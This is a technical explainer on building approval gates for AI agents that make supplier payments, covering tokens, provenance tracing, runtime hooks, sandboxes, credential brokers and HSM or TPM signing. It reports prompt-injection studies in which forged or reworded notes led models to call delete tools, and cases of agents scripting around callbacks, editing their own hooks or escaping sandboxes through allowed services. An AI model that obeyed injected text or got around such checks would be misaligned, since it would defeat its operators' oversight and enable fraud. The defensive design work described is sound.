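**A second token for the same approval.** Even a single database of used tokens may not prevent a second payment. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that marking a token as used stops only that token. Suppose a reply gets lost and the agent's program asks the approval service for another token. The service finds the manager's approval on file and issues a token with a fresh nonce. Both tokens are valid, so the agent could pay twice. The remedy is to keep a lasting record of the approval itself and allow only one payment across all its tokens.

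Suppose the gate admits a payment and commits the transaction, but the machine loses power before it contacts the bank. The approval is recorded as used, but no money has moved. If the service tries the token again, the gate refuses it as a replay. Skipping the check may lead the service to pay twice, because it may not be able to tell whether the crash happened just before or just after the bank call.

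Wang produced such a crash by killing the process after the commit. The gate refused to admit the action again, and his test program then successfully re-sent the saved request within the pass's five-minute life. His prototype has no way to recover after that. File storage is also an easy case, because the storage service can refuse to overwrite an existing file and the program can compare the contents. For payments, the company needs the bank to treat two instructions with the same reference as one. Without such an agreement with the receiver, according to *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, a gate can limit how often it admits an action but cannot guarantee that the effect happens exactly once. The company's screens should therefore show the payment as "released" after the commit and as "paid" only after the bank confirms it.

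A gate can release a payment it should block if its information is out of date. Suppose a supplier phones at 9:04 to say that criminals have taken over its bank account. A clerk blocks the supplier in the purchasing system, but the gate uses a copy that updates overnight. At 9:05 the payment matches the token and the token matches the gate's copy, so the money goes to the criminals. Comparing digests cannot reveal the problem because both sides of the comparison are equally old. The gate can check the purchasing system at the moment of release, but then it depends on that system. If it loses the connection, it must either refuse the payment or risk acting on outdated information, unless the purchasing system has locked the relevant facts for a set period. A short expiry time limits the damage but does not remove the problem. Signed hardware reports about a machine's software can also be out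 of date.

### Separating the decision from the authority to pay

Wu and colleagues deal with several of these cases in their specification, EBL-Core, by splitting approval into a decision, a release contract, a grant and a redemption. In the payment example, the decision is "allow". The release contract records what was allowed, under which policy versions, on what evidence and until when. The grant is the authority to make the payment. Redemption is the attempt to use that authority, including all the checks involved.

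Because the release contract and the grant are separate, a company can archive the contract for auditors without anyone being able to use it to carry out the action. A refusal can also have a release contract, but it can never produce a grant. The grant starts as "issued" and ends permanently as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". If the manager withdraws her approval while the payment service is trying to use it, whichever change is recorded first takes effect. A company can still put the contract and the grant in one token, as in the table above, provided the gate keeps the grant's state in its own database.

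EBL-Core is stricter than Wang's design about the payment itself. It requires the check, the change to "consumed" and the protected effect to happen as one indivisible step. A company whose gate sends instructions to an outside bank cannot do this alone, because its database transaction does not cover the bank's ledger. The bank would have to check and consume the grant as it debits the account, or offer something equivalent.

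The specification also voids a grant if the policy version, the evidence or the recorded context has changed. In Wu and colleagues' example, the context includes the account's balance and the ledger version. If the rule were applied literally, any other payment from the same account would cancel every outstanding approval. A busy finance department would need to choose the recorded facts more carefully. For example, it could record that the balance was sufficient and check this again at release.

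Wu and colleagues tested a small implementation for transfers. All 34 static test cases gave the expected decision and reason, and 15 further checks on altered or expired records gave the specified results. They also ran 100 trials in which 32 requests tried to redeem the same grant at once. In each trial, one request succeeded and one test effect occurred. In another 100 trials, a withdrawal raced against a redemption, and no effect occurred when the withdrawal came first.

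These tests used a store in one computer's memory and a simulated effect, so they provide little evidence about databases spread over several machines or about real banks. The implementation also has a separate verifier that recomputes each decision. During development, the verifier and the main program classified an empty recipient field differently, which led to a correction. But the two programs share the code that produces canonical actions and digests, so an error in that code could go undetected.

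According to the paper, EBL-Core does not show that the structured request reflects what a person wanted, that the evidence is true or that the policy is right. It also does not show that every route to the effect passes through the gate, or that the receiving system does what the instruction says.

### Approving ahead of time

Because the token carries the approval, the company can get approval before it needs to pay. Wang measured what this saves with a program that wrote 4,800 small files to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. In the synchronous half of the test, a worker picked up each write and then requested approval. In the prepared half, the program obtained approvals for a batch first. Both halves used the same approval service, the same gate and one fresh pass per write.

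The delay at the final boundary runs from when a worker picks up the request until the gate permits it. The table gives its 95th percentile, the value that 95 per cent of the writes did not exceed. The full lifecycle runs from the start of preparation to the verified write.

| Workers | Final boundary, synchronous | Final boundary, prepared | Mean full lifecycle, synchronous | Mean full lifecycle, prepared |
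|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 ms | 11.4 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45.4 ms | 10.3 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334.0 ms | 9.8 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Preparation shortened the last step but lengthened the whole process, mostly because approved writes waited for the rest of their batch. Wang presents this as a choice about where to spend the time and does not claim an overall speedup. He ran the test on his own deployment, and an automatic rule gave the approvals, so the timings include no human delay.

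For supplier payments, a third of a second hardly matters when a manager may take an hour to answer. It matters more that an approval obtained early has longer to become outdated. Preparing makes sense if the details are already final and the payment has to wait anyway, for instance until its due date. A five-minute token would expire during that wait, so the company would need either a longer expiry time or a fresh check of the supplier's status on the day.

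### Where each field came from

None of these checks catches a false account number that was already in the request when the manager saw it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this by tracing where each field of an action came from.

His system separates the agent's trusted sources, such as the company's policies and approval records, from text that an outsider could have written. It also protects the fields of an action that select or authorise its effect. A protected field cannot take its value directly from outside text, but trusted code can validate a particular value and release it for use only in one particular field.

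On a supplier payment, the invoice's amount could enter the amount field only after ordinary code had matched it to the purchase order. The account number would come from the supplier record, never from the invoice. The agent could still quote the invoice in a note to the manager, but if another agent later read the note, the quotation would again count as outside text.

The system traces what influenced each value as well as where it was copied from. Suppose the records contain two genuine suppliers with similar names, and a sentence hidden in the invoice persuades the agent to choose the wrong one. The account number comes from a trusted record, but the choice comes from the invoice, so the system rejects it. The same rule applies to the decision to pay, so a line such as "send again if no receipt arrives" must not cause a second payment. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires separate, single-use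 authority for the call itself. The gate ties that authority, the evidence for each field and the exact effect to one canonical action before the action runs.

In his tests, checking only that a request had the right structure allowed unauthorised execution in all 192 cases, while the full system never did. In 400 live runs with coding agents, he observed no unauthorised field, effect or call getting through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169 runs, 73 produced output that the software could not read, 61 never obtained authorisation for their effect, and 35 ran with authorisation but failed at the task. This breakdown does not show how many of those tasks the agents would have finished without the gate.

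The tracing is only as reliable as the records behind it. A company that runs its own model can control what information the model uses to write each protected field. If someone else hosts the model, the company knows what it sent but cannot see what happened inside. Writing the rules also takes effort. An audit of 24 kinds of action with 149 fields initially found 18 faults in the rules, half of them severe, including approvals expressed in ordinary language and releases that were valid for too many fields.

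Payments have few enough fields to allow a simpler arrangement. The agent proposes which purchase order an invoice belongs to. Ordinary code then checks the match and fills in the payee, account number and amount from the company's own records, so the agent writes none of these fields in the payment the manager approves.

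## Software gates: inside the agent's program, outside it, and at the target service

The company can run its payment check inside the agent's own program, in separate software that the agent cannot edit, or at the bank. The code may be identical in each place, but where it runs determines who can change it and how a payment could bypass it.

| Where the check runs | Who can alter it | Routes that avoid it |
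|---|---|---|
| In the agent's program | Its developers, and anyone who can edit its files or settings, often including the agent | Any tool, script or program that lacks the check |
| In separate software between the agent and the bank | That software's administrators, or an intruder who takes over its machine | Any credential or connection that works without it, such as the treasury department's upload tool |
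| At the bank | The bank, and whoever manages the company's settings there | Kinds of instruction that the bank's rule leaves out, such as telephone orders |

### Asking the model to wait

The easiest gate to build is a sentence in the prompt that tells the agent to ask before paying more than $10,000. Anyone who can put text in front of the model can contradict that sentence. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) measured how often models act on the contradicting text. In one test, an agent that managed files had a stored note telling it to preserve them and a forged note, made to look like a high-priority system notice, telling it to delete them all. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the delete tool in all 150 trials. The prompt itself did not forbid deletion, so the model had to choose between the two notes.

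The forged authority may not have mattered much, because all ten model services in a related test also carried out a casual request that gave a reason for the deletion but claimed no authority.

Models did much better when the prompt explicitly forbade deletion. Fifteen models, facing newly written attacks, made the forbidden call in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76 per cent), and one model made 120 of those calls. Leong changed the prompt and the attacks together, so the prohibition may not explain all of the improvement. A failure rate of 1.76 per cent is still too high if a fraudster can send the company a hundred invoices.

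A fraudster can also choose the wording. GPT-5.5 never obeyed messages full of system markers in capitals, but it called the delete tool in 84 per cent of trials when the message calmly asked for routine maintenance. It called the tool in every trial when the message claimed that everyone agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four reworded attacks, but the fourth, which put the deletion third on a list of mundane tasks, worked in 69.3 per cent of trials. An automated attacker took 50 queries to find a wording that always got past the best prompt defence on GPT-4.1-mini, but found none that worked on Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries.

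A company may well have a model that resists such text, but it can't be sure of having the same model next month, because the provider can change what runs under a given name. Under one fixed set of conditions, Leong found that GPT-4.1 made the forbidden call in 1 of 126 trials on one of the provider's back-end deployments and in 16 of 74 on another.

These rates also depend on what counts as a failure. In a set of 14,294 trials, the average rate was 1.21 per cent if only delete calls naming the protected folder counted, 12.9 per cent if calls on a parent folder counted too, and 20.2 per cent if any delete call counted. Deleting the parent folder also destroys the protected one, so a company that tests its own prompt should count failures by their effect rather than by the exact call it expected. Nobody has independently repeated Leong's study. Its second version, from October 2026, withdrew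 several claims, including one that models often recognised a forged order and obeyed it anyway.

### Callbacks, hooks and a second model

An approval callback is code in the agent's runtime that pauses before a listed tool runs, shows the call to a person and continues only if the person agrees. A hook is a script that the runtime starts at a set point, often just before each tool call, and that can cancel the call. Both are an improvement on an instruction in the model's prompt because hidden text in an invoice cannot change how they run.

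Developers attach these callbacks to particular tools, but the company needs to control an effect, such as a payment, whichever tool produces it. Suppose the callback guards a tool named "send payment" and the agent can also run shell commands. The agent could write a short program that contacts the bank directly, and the callback would never run. Leong's own test system had a similar gap, because the gate's list of privileged tools omitted a code-execution tool that Gemini 2.5 Pro named in three calls. The test system returned a dummy result, so no harm followed, but a live system might have run the code.

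The agent may also be able to edit the hook, because many coding agents work in the same folders that hold their own settings. Moving the hook to a folder that only an administrator can write to closes this gap, though the shell command still works.

A second model can review each call before it runs, and it will catch some mistakes that fixed rules miss, such as an invoice for an implausibly large quantity of paper clips. But it may miss whatever the first model missed. When Leong told models to reflect before acting, they still made the deletion call 509 times, and they called the order forged or doubtful in only 25 of those responses. A reviewer is harder to manipulate if it reads only the structured payment and the purchase order, not the invoice's free text. Even so, its approval is a prediction that the payment is fine, and the company should not treat it as the manager's approval.

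### KAIJU's four variables

A more careful design keeps the check in the runtime but doesn't let the model control any of its settings. In *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026), the model writes a plan of tool calls, and a separate execution layer carries it out. Before each call, this layer checks four variables, each set by a different party.

| Variable | Who sets it | What it might be for the payment agent |
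|---|---|---|
| Scope | Company policy | The agent may read invoices, look up purchase orders and request payments |
| Intent | Whoever starts the task | 0 for a routine scheduled job, 1 for a human operator, 2 for an explicit override |
| Impact | The tool's author | 0 for reading, 1 for a payment up to $10,000, 2 for a larger one |
| Clearance | An outside service | Yes or no for this payee and this amount |

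Let t be the tool, p its parameters and u the user. S is the set of tools in scope, I the impact, i the intent, c the highest impact that the scope permits for this tool, and C the answer from the clearance service. The call runs only if

t ∈ S, I(t, p) ≤ min(i, c), and C(t, p, u) = allow.

The gate runs the quick checks first and contacts the clearance service only if they pass. If that service is down or too slow, the gate blocks the call.

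For invoice 7731, the impact is 2, so an operator working at intent 1 cannot release it. Raising the intent to 2 would let through both this payment and every other large payment in the same task, so intent is too coarse for approving a single payment. Clearance can be used for this because the outside service receives the tool's name and parameters. The company could have that service check for the manager's approval token and compare the token's digest with the payment.

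Guerin and Guerin argue that compromising one variable does not compromise the gate, but this holds only if another variable would have blocked the call. If the tool's author forgets to raise the impact for payments in yen, and the clearance service has no rule about amounts, that one mistake compromises the gate.

KAIJU also tells the model only that a step failed, not why, which stops the model from rewording a request until the policy accepts it. However, after any failed step, the system asks a model for replacement steps, which may use other tools, and it has no option to ask the user. A refusal for lack of approval could therefore start a search for another way to pay the supplier. Telling the agent that it may stop would make this less likely without revealing the rule.

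The published evaluation measured speed and completion on 40 queries. On the hardest ten, KAIJU's fastest mode averaged 25.2 seconds and completed all ten, while a conventional agent averaged 43.7 seconds and completed eight. The evaluation included no attacks on the gate, so the results do not show how well the gate resists them.

### Moving the check out of the agent's reach

The scope, intent and impact checks in KAIJU run in the agent framework's own code, so a flaw or an edit there could disable all three. Checks that run in a separate process under its own user account are harder for the agent to tamper with, because the operating system stops it from changing that process's files or memory.

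In two experiments, Leong moved the decision outside the model. The larger one tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4,500 trials, of which 3,750 were attacks and 750 were harmless requests. Attacks succeeded in 18.5 per cent of trials without a defence and in none under full enforcement. But the test had already labelled the source of each text, so the filter only had to read the label and block the request before it reached the model. Full enforcement also blocked every harmless privileged request that came from a user or a tool, so a payment gate with that rule would reject genuine invoices as well as forged ones.

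The separate test of cryptographic enforcement is more informative about a usable gate. In its 1,350 trials, every stored record needed a keyed hash, and software outside the model rejected any record whose hash, age or nonce was wrong. The software rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. It never called the model in those trials, so the result shows that the code works as written but is not evidence of how models behave.

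The remaining 600 trials reached a model. To delete a file, the surrounding program needed a token that covered a particular folder. The model never saw the token, and the gate compared the token's folder with the path in the model's actual call. Models tried 83 deletions outside the permitted folder, and the gate stopped them all. In 34 of these attempts, the path went through a symbolic link, an entry in the permitted folder that points somewhere else. A check that only read the path as text would have allowed all 34.

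The gate did not stop deletions inside the permitted folder. In 42 trials, a correctly signed record contained an attacker's request to delete something there, and the deletion went ahead in 31. Security engineers call a program that uses its own legitimate authority for somebody else's purpose a confused deputy. A token that lets the agent pay any registered supplier up to $50,000 would have the same weakness, because hidden text could determine which supplier gets paid. A token valid only for invoice 7731 would prevent that.

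Legitimate deletions at first succeeded in 120 of 150 trials. Most of the failures came from a limit on the model's output length, and with a higher limit, 144 succeeded. Leong's attack tests also found a bug in the gate. A record dated ten minutes in the future passed the freshness check because its calculated age was negative. Exploiting the bug required the signing key or a signer's help, but a payment gate that accepts dates from another machine could easily have the same fault.

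A sandbox uses the operating system to confine a program, and any program it starts, to certain files, processes and network connections. A script written by the agent therefore gets no extra access. An administrator outside the sandbox can change the rules, and a flaw in the operating system's kernel may let a program escape. Perhaps more often, a program escapes through something the rules allow, such as the package service in OpenAI's tests.

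A network gateway inspects requests as they leave the sandbox. It can allow a request to list invoices and block a request to create a payment, even if both go to the same address. If the traffic is encrypted, the gateway can read little beyond the destination unless the company lets it decrypt and re-encrypt the connection. A gateway that does this becomes part of the trusted computing base, because whoever controls it can read and alter every payment.

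### Why withholding the credential matters more than inspecting the call

A gateway that inspects calls has to recognise every harmful one. An agent that holds the bank credentials could get a payment past it by using a format the gateway does not parse, or by sending the payment to a permitted server that forwards it to the bank. If a credential broker holds the credentials instead, the bank will reject a payment sent by either route, even if nobody foresaw it. The broker also follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, because a missing broker rule blocks a legitimate job, whereas a missing inspection rule lets a payment through.

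With a broker, the agent sends its payment request without any bank key. The broker identifies the agent, checks the approval token and uses the approved payment to build the message to the bank. It then adds the key, sends the message over its own connection and returns the result to the agent. It must remove the key from anything it sends back, including error messages, since some services repeat part of a request when they reject it.

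Some brokers give the agent a short-lived credential instead of keeping a lasting key and using it on the agent's behalf. HashiCorp Vault can do this and can restrict what the agent reaches with the credential, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a leak, but they are weaker than keeping the key away from the agent, because an agent with a five-minute bank credential can make any payment the credential permits in that time. A logged-in browser raises the same problem, because the agent can use the open session without seeing a password.

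Withholding credentials also meets the hardest condition of the theorem about Bhattarai and Vu's Command Gate, which is that every action passes through the authorisation function. Careful programming and testing can make the function itself work correctly, but they cannot make every payment pass through it. The company has to ensure that by removing the agent's other means of paying.

The theorem also assumes a finite list of action types. "Pay an invoice" fits easily. "Run a shell command" technically fits too, as one action with a text parameter, but the authorisation function would have to predict what arbitrary code will do. Bhattarai and Vu therefore rule out open-ended execution, and they answer the objection that this is too restrictive by letting each company choose its own list. They also split the agent into a planner and a worker. The planner reads invoices and other untrusted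 text but cannot use privileged tools. The worker can use those tools through the gate but sees only labelled summaries or extracted fields.

### NVIDIA's OpenShell

The open-source program OpenShell combines several of these controls. NVIDIA (2026) describes a sandbox for the agent, a supervisor that checks outgoing requests and controls access to credentials, and a gateway that manages the sandboxes and their policies. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, the supervisor runs separately from the sandbox, and the agent can reach the network only through it. OpenShell denies permissions by default, and its rules can specify the program making a request and the request's destination, method and path. NVIDIA says that existing coding agents can run in OpenShell without changes because these controls sit outside the agent.

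An agent that needs more access can ask for it, and a reviewer then approves or rejects a change to the policy. OpenShell adds a policy prover, a program that checks whether the permissions in a policy stay below a ceiling set by the organisation. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces the technique with Z3, a program that looks for values that satisfy a logical formula. Let P(r) mean that the proposed policy allows request r, and C(r) that the ceiling allows it. The solver looks for a request that makes

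P(r) and not C(r)

true. If it proves that no such request exists, the policy is within the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling lets the agent read payments but not create them, and a proposed rule allows "any method" on the payments address. The solver would return a request to create a payment as a counterexample. Trying out sample requests might miss this case, whereas the proof covers every request that the formulas can describe. It cannot tell whether the ceiling is sensible or whether the supervisor follows the policy correctly.

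NVIDIA tested the arrangement by having agents try to obtain write access to a protected GitHub repository. Biometric Update reports ten sessions of 30 minutes and two of two hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and mistakenly approved one malformed proposal that contained write authority. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it became active, and no agent wrote to the repository.

That is about 46 decisions an hour, which helps to explain why a company would want to automate the reviewer. The error rate was one in 416. If later decisions went wrong independently at that rate, the chance of at least one mistaken approval in 1,000 decisions would be about 91 per cent. The real chance could be much higher or lower, because one error is too few for a good estimate and attackers learn from refusals. Either way, a reviewer with this record needs a deterministic check behind it.

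The strength of that check is less clear. OpenShell may have rejected the proposal because it was malformed, which would show only that a format check worked. A well-formed proposal with too much authority would have tested the ceiling more directly. The experiment also ran for only nine hours against one kind of target, and NVIDIA was testing its own product.

NVIDIA told Reuters that OpenShell and Sentry, its separate hardware monitor, could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*. The claim is plausible, because OpenShell's controls also apply to generated code and sub-agents, and it can keep real credentials out of the sandbox. But OpenAI's agents got out through a service that staff had deliberately made available. A policy that allowed that service would have needed rules narrow enough to block the way the agents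 used it, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have written such rules beforehand.

OpenShell's approvals are too broad to control supplier payments on their own. NVIDIA explains that approvals update a running sandbox's policy, so one approval could let the agent create many payments. The company can use OpenShell to confine the agent and make the payment service its only route to the bank, but the payment service must still require a token for each large payment.

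### Putting the check beside the effect

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) puts the final check in the executor, the program that performs an action. A separate governor converts the proposed action into a canonical form and decides whether to allow it, deny it or wait for a person. The governor signs its decision, and the executor refuses any action that lacks a matching signed approval. The same check applies if an agent reaches the executor through a different software library or calls it directly.

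In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 direct calls failed, as did all 10,000 calls through another library. When he sent the same action a million times from 64 workers, it never ran twice. A typical decision took 2.24 milliseconds on a single Apple computer, and 95 per cent took 9.61 milliseconds or less. Bhattarai and Vu had proposed a median of less than 50 milliseconds as a target, so speed is little reason to leave out such a check.

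Fatmi's coverage figure does not fit his other figures. He defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid approval, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, this means 7 attempts in 10,000 ran without approval, although his table of attacks shows none. He attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, which suggests that he counted attempts the executor had refused. A company should resolve this ambiguity before relying on the figure, because seven unapproved payments in 10,000 would be a serious failure.

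The executor covers only the actions that it performs. If the treasury department's upload tool has its own bank credentials, its payments never reach Faramesh. All the company's payments do go through the bank. Many business accounts let a customer require a second person's authorisation above a set amount, restrict payees to a list, or give each user a separate limit. If the bank applies such a rule to every kind of instruction, the rule covers the agent, the nightly file, a clerk with a stolen password, and any payment route missing from the company's own list of routes.

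Software companies use the same idea for code. A code-hosting service such as GitHub can protect a branch, usually the one from which the company builds its product, so that every change to it needs other people's approval. The rule runs on the host, so it applies whether the change comes from an agent, one of its sub-agents or a developer's laptop. The host should be set to cancel approvals when new code arrives, so that they cover only the version the reviewer saw. If the settings exempt administrators, they also exempt any agent with an administrator's credentials.

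A protected branch does not control what runs on the company's servers, since somebody may build a program from other code and install it. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg adds a check before a program starts on Borg, the system that starts and manages programs in Google's data centres. It compares evidence of where the program came from with the policy for that service. The policy can require, for example, that a second person reviewed the source code and that a trusted build system produced the program from it. If the payment company had such a check, an engineer could not quietly replace the payment service with a version compiled on her laptop, but a harmful change that fooled the reviewer would still pass.

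A check at the target service is also less likely to be bypassed during an outage. If a separate clearance service fails while the bank is still working, staff will want to pay suppliers without clearance. When the bank performs the check itself, an outage usually stops both the check and the payment, so staff aren't tempted to bypass it.

But the target service often lacks the context for a good decision. The bank sees a payee, an account number, an amount and perhaps a reference. It does not know whether the machine parts arrived, whether invoice 7731 duplicates an earlier one, or whether the manager withdrew her approval ten minutes ago. It may not know that an agent is involved. If the agent, the payment service and the treasury staff all use one bank login, the bank cannot apply a stricter rule to any one of them, so the company should give each its own login and limit.

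The payment company can divide the work accordingly. Its own payment service checks the invoice, the purchase order and the token, because it has that information. The bank requires the finance manager's own authorisation for any payment above $10,000, whatever route the payment took. She could approve twice, once on each system, or only at the bank after the payment service has done its checks. A single approval saves her time, but she would have less information if the bank's screen doesn't show the invoice, which it may not.

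### Where a coding agent's controls fit

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has controls at more than one level. A team can write instructions in a project file called CLAUDE.md, but these work only as far as the model follows them. The agent's program runs hooks and applies permission rules, which allow a tool call, deny it or ask the user first. An organisation can put the rules in managed settings that ordinary users cannot override. Fewer people can then alter the check, but it still runs in the same program.

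Rules that match the text of a command are easy to get around by accident. If a rule denies the command that sends code to the company's repository, the agent might write a script that does the same thing under another name. The sandbox for shell commands that Anthropic added in 2025 handles this case better, because the operating system confines the command and everything it starts, and their network traffic has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox. If the proxy blocks the code host, both the command and the script fail. However, the sandbox has to be on, and it applies only to shell commands. Other tools still depend on the permission rules. Running the whole agent inside OpenShell would put those tools behind an outside check as well.

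These controls apply only to the machine where the agent is running. If the agent copies a developer's access key into a script that another server runs, neither the permission rules nor the sandbox will apply to the change the script sends. A protected branch would still block the change until somebody approved it.

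## Hardware keys and trustworthy confirmation by the approver

A credential broker keeps the bank key away from the agent, but an intruder who takes over the broker's server can copy the key and keep making payments from elsewhere after the company has cleaned up the server. Storing the key in dedicated hardware can prevent copying. The intruder could still use the hardware to sign payments, so the device should also require a person's approval before it signs a payment.

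### How a key can make an approval necessary

Suppose the bank accepts payments above $10,000 only if they are digitally signed with one registered key. The private key exists only inside a device, which signs a payment only after verifying an approval. No large payment can then go out without approval, whatever programs run on the company's servers.

The arrangement fails if the bank also takes telephone orders, or if an engineer has a backup copy of the key on a laptop.

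NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) classify a key as exportable unless protected hardware generates, stores and uses it, out of reach of software. The computer's main processor must also be unable to reprogram that hardware to release the key. NIST requires non-exportable keys at its highest level of assurance. Passkeys that sync between a phone and a laptop do not qualify, because syncing copies the key.

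The bank's list of registered keys also needs protection, because an administrator who can add her own key to it can sign payments without touching the approver's device.

### An HSM that waits for two approvers

The company generates its payment key inside an HSM, forbids export and registers the public half with the bank. It names the finance manager, the controller and the head of treasury as approvers, and loads their public keys into the HSM. Each of them has a private key on a device of their own. For invoice 7731, a two-of-three quorum would work like this:

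1. The payment service sends the canonical payment to the HSM and requests a signature.
2. The HSM computes the payment's digest and returns it with a fresh nonce.
3. The manager and the controller each read the payment on their own device, which signs the digest and the nonce.
4. The payment service collects both signatures and passes them to the HSM. It cannot forge them, so a compromised payment service could only delay or lose them.
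5. The HSM verifies the signatures with the public keys it already holds. It checks that they come from two different approvers and cover the same payment and nonce.
6. The HSM marks the nonce as used and signs the payment.
7. The bank verifies the HSM's signature and debits the account.

Some HSMs advertised as having "quorum approval" require the quorum only for administrative work, such as creating users. In others, the approvers unlock a key for a session, for instance by inserting smart cards, and any program with access can then sign one payment after another until the session ends. That protects the key from theft, but it doesn't make the approval of invoice 7731 binding. The company needs an HSM that checks the quorum for every signature, or one that can run the company's own small program inside its protected boundary. That program then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

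Changes to the approvers' public keys and to the threshold should need at least the same quorum as a payment.

### A TPM policy that covers one command

Many ordinary servers and laptops contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which can enforce a similar condition. Its TPM2_PolicySigned command makes the use of a key depend on a signature from outside the TPM.

When an administrator creates the payment key, she attaches a policy digest to it. A TPM builds this digest by hashing each condition together with the previous result. According to *TPM2_PolicySigned_REQUEST*, a page of documentation for a TPM programming library, the TPM2_PolicySigned command adds the name of the outside signing key to the digest. That name is derived from the public key, so nobody can substitute another approver without changing the policy. The administrator also has to disable password access to the payment key,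 because otherwise someone with the password could use the key without the approver's signature.

Once a payment is ready, the payment service opens a policy session and the TPM returns a fresh nonce. The service prepares the exact command that will ask the TPM to sign the bank instruction, and computes a command-parameter hash, or cpHash. As the manual page for tpm2-tools' *tpm2_policysigned* explains, this hash fixes the command, its handle and its parameter values. Here the handle identifies the payment key, and the parameters include the digest of the bank instruction. The manager's device then signs

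aHash = H(nonceTPM ‖ expiration ‖ cpHashA ‖ policyRef),

a formula that appears in the TPM code in Android's source repository. H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The four inputs are the session's nonce, a time limit, the command-parameter hash and an optional label for the kind of approval.

The TPM recomputes aHash from its own copy of the inputs and verifies the manager's signature. It then records in the session that she has approved and which command she approved. When the payment service sends the signing command, the TPM compares the session's policy digest with the one attached to the key, and the command's parameter hash with the approved one. If someone has changed the supplier's account number in the meantime, the parameter hashes differ and the TPM does not sign.

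Several of these protections are optional, and a programmer who leaves one out will still have a gate that appears to work:

- Without the session's nonce, the approval is not limited to one session, so somebody could present it again.
- Without the parameter hash, the approval covers any use of the key that the rest of the policy allows, including a payment the manager has never seen.
- With an expiration of zero, tpm2-tools sets no time limit on the approval.
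- With a negative expiration, the TPM also returns a ticket, which can stand in for a new signature until it expires.

Broken by Design's tutorial *TPM2 PolicySigned* explains that the ticket saves people from repeatedly entering a PIN or presenting a fingerprint within a short time. But for payments, it would remove the person from the second approval. Even a ticket limited to one command could help somebody sign the same payment twice.

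A related tpm2-tools command, *tpm2_policycphash*, puts a parameter hash directly into the policy, with no outside signature. This suits commands whose details the administrator knows in advance. Supplier payments differ every time, so the company needs the signed version.

A TPM policy can also require a quorum. Chaining two signed conditions requires both approvers to sign, and the policy can accept any one of several such combinations. A two-of-three quorum would accept manager and controller, manager and treasurer, or controller and treasurer. A three-of-five quorum would need ten combinations, and an HSM may be easier to manage at that size.

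The TPM receives only a digest, so it cannot check what the digest represents. The manager cannot check this either if the payment service computes the hash and sends nothing else to her device. Her device has to receive the payment itself, display it, and compute the hash from what it displays.

### A touch, a fingerprint and an agreement

Many companies would give the manager a security key, a small device that signs when she touches it. Web Authentication (WebAuthn) is the standard websites use for these keys and for passkeys. W3C, which sets web standards, published WebAuthn Level 3 as a Recommendation on 25 August 2026. It gives separate definitions for several things that vendors often treat as the same.

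| Evidence | What the manager does | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User presence | Touches the key | Somebody else may have touched it |
| User verification | Enters a PIN or presents a fingerprint | A colleague may know the PIN; she may not know what she is signing |
| Authentication intent | Responds explicitly to this request | She may think that she is logging in |
| Agreement to displayed details | Reads the payment and confirms it | The display may be false; the payment may be a mistake |

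A test of user presence yields only yes or no. User verification is meant to tell individual users apart, but W3C warns that it does not concretely identify the person to the website. Several people can enrol their fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN. If two approvers in a quorum know each other's PINs and leave their keys in the same drawer, either of them can give both approvals.

W3C defines user consent as the user agreeing with what they are being asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. A touch or a PIN often serves as a sign of consent, but neither the device nor the website can measure whether the user understood the prompt.

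Under NIST's definition, a login process demonstrates authentication intent if the user has to respond explicitly to each request. This makes it harder for malicious software on the user's laptop to use the key without their knowledge. A face scan may not be enough, since a phone's front camera can capture the user's face while they are doing something else. In that case, NIST requires an explicit action such as pressing a button.

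Gervais points out in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask for approval* that intent to log in is still not approval of a payment. Suppose malicious software on the manager's laptop waits until she logs in to her email and then sends a payment request to her security key. The key blinks as it always does, and she touches it. The resulting signature demonstrates presence and intent, and also verification if she entered her PIN, even though she never saw the payment.

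NIST has also stopped accepting a common kind of login prompt, in which the user compares a number on the login page with one on their phone and presses "approve" if they match. Users approved without comparing the numbers, and attackers exploited this by sending repeated requests until someone approved one just to stop the prompts. NIST now requires the user to transfer a code between the login session and the phone. The code must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. Choosing the right number from a short list is not enough, because the user might guess it.

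This remedy does not fit an agent's requests very well. The code shows that the person with the phone is taking part in the login session, but the manager has no session of her own when the agent prepares a payment. A request arrives on her phone much as it would in an attack. The company could instead hold requests in a queue that she opens when she is ready. For a new supplier, it could ask her to type the last four digits of the account number from the signed contract, so that she has to consult a record the agent did not write. This takes longer than a touch, so it is practical only if the company keeps the number of approvals small.

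### A code for one payee and one amount

European payment law has addressed part of this problem for years. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the EU's standard for strong customer authentication, applies to remote electronic payments. As Gervais summarises it, the payer must know the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either must invalidate the code. The industry calls this dynamic linking.

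The rule protects two details of the payment in the same way that the payment gate's digest comparison protects the whole payment. An ordinary login code would not give this protection, because it shows only that the payer was present, and an attacker could use the payer's session to make a different payment.

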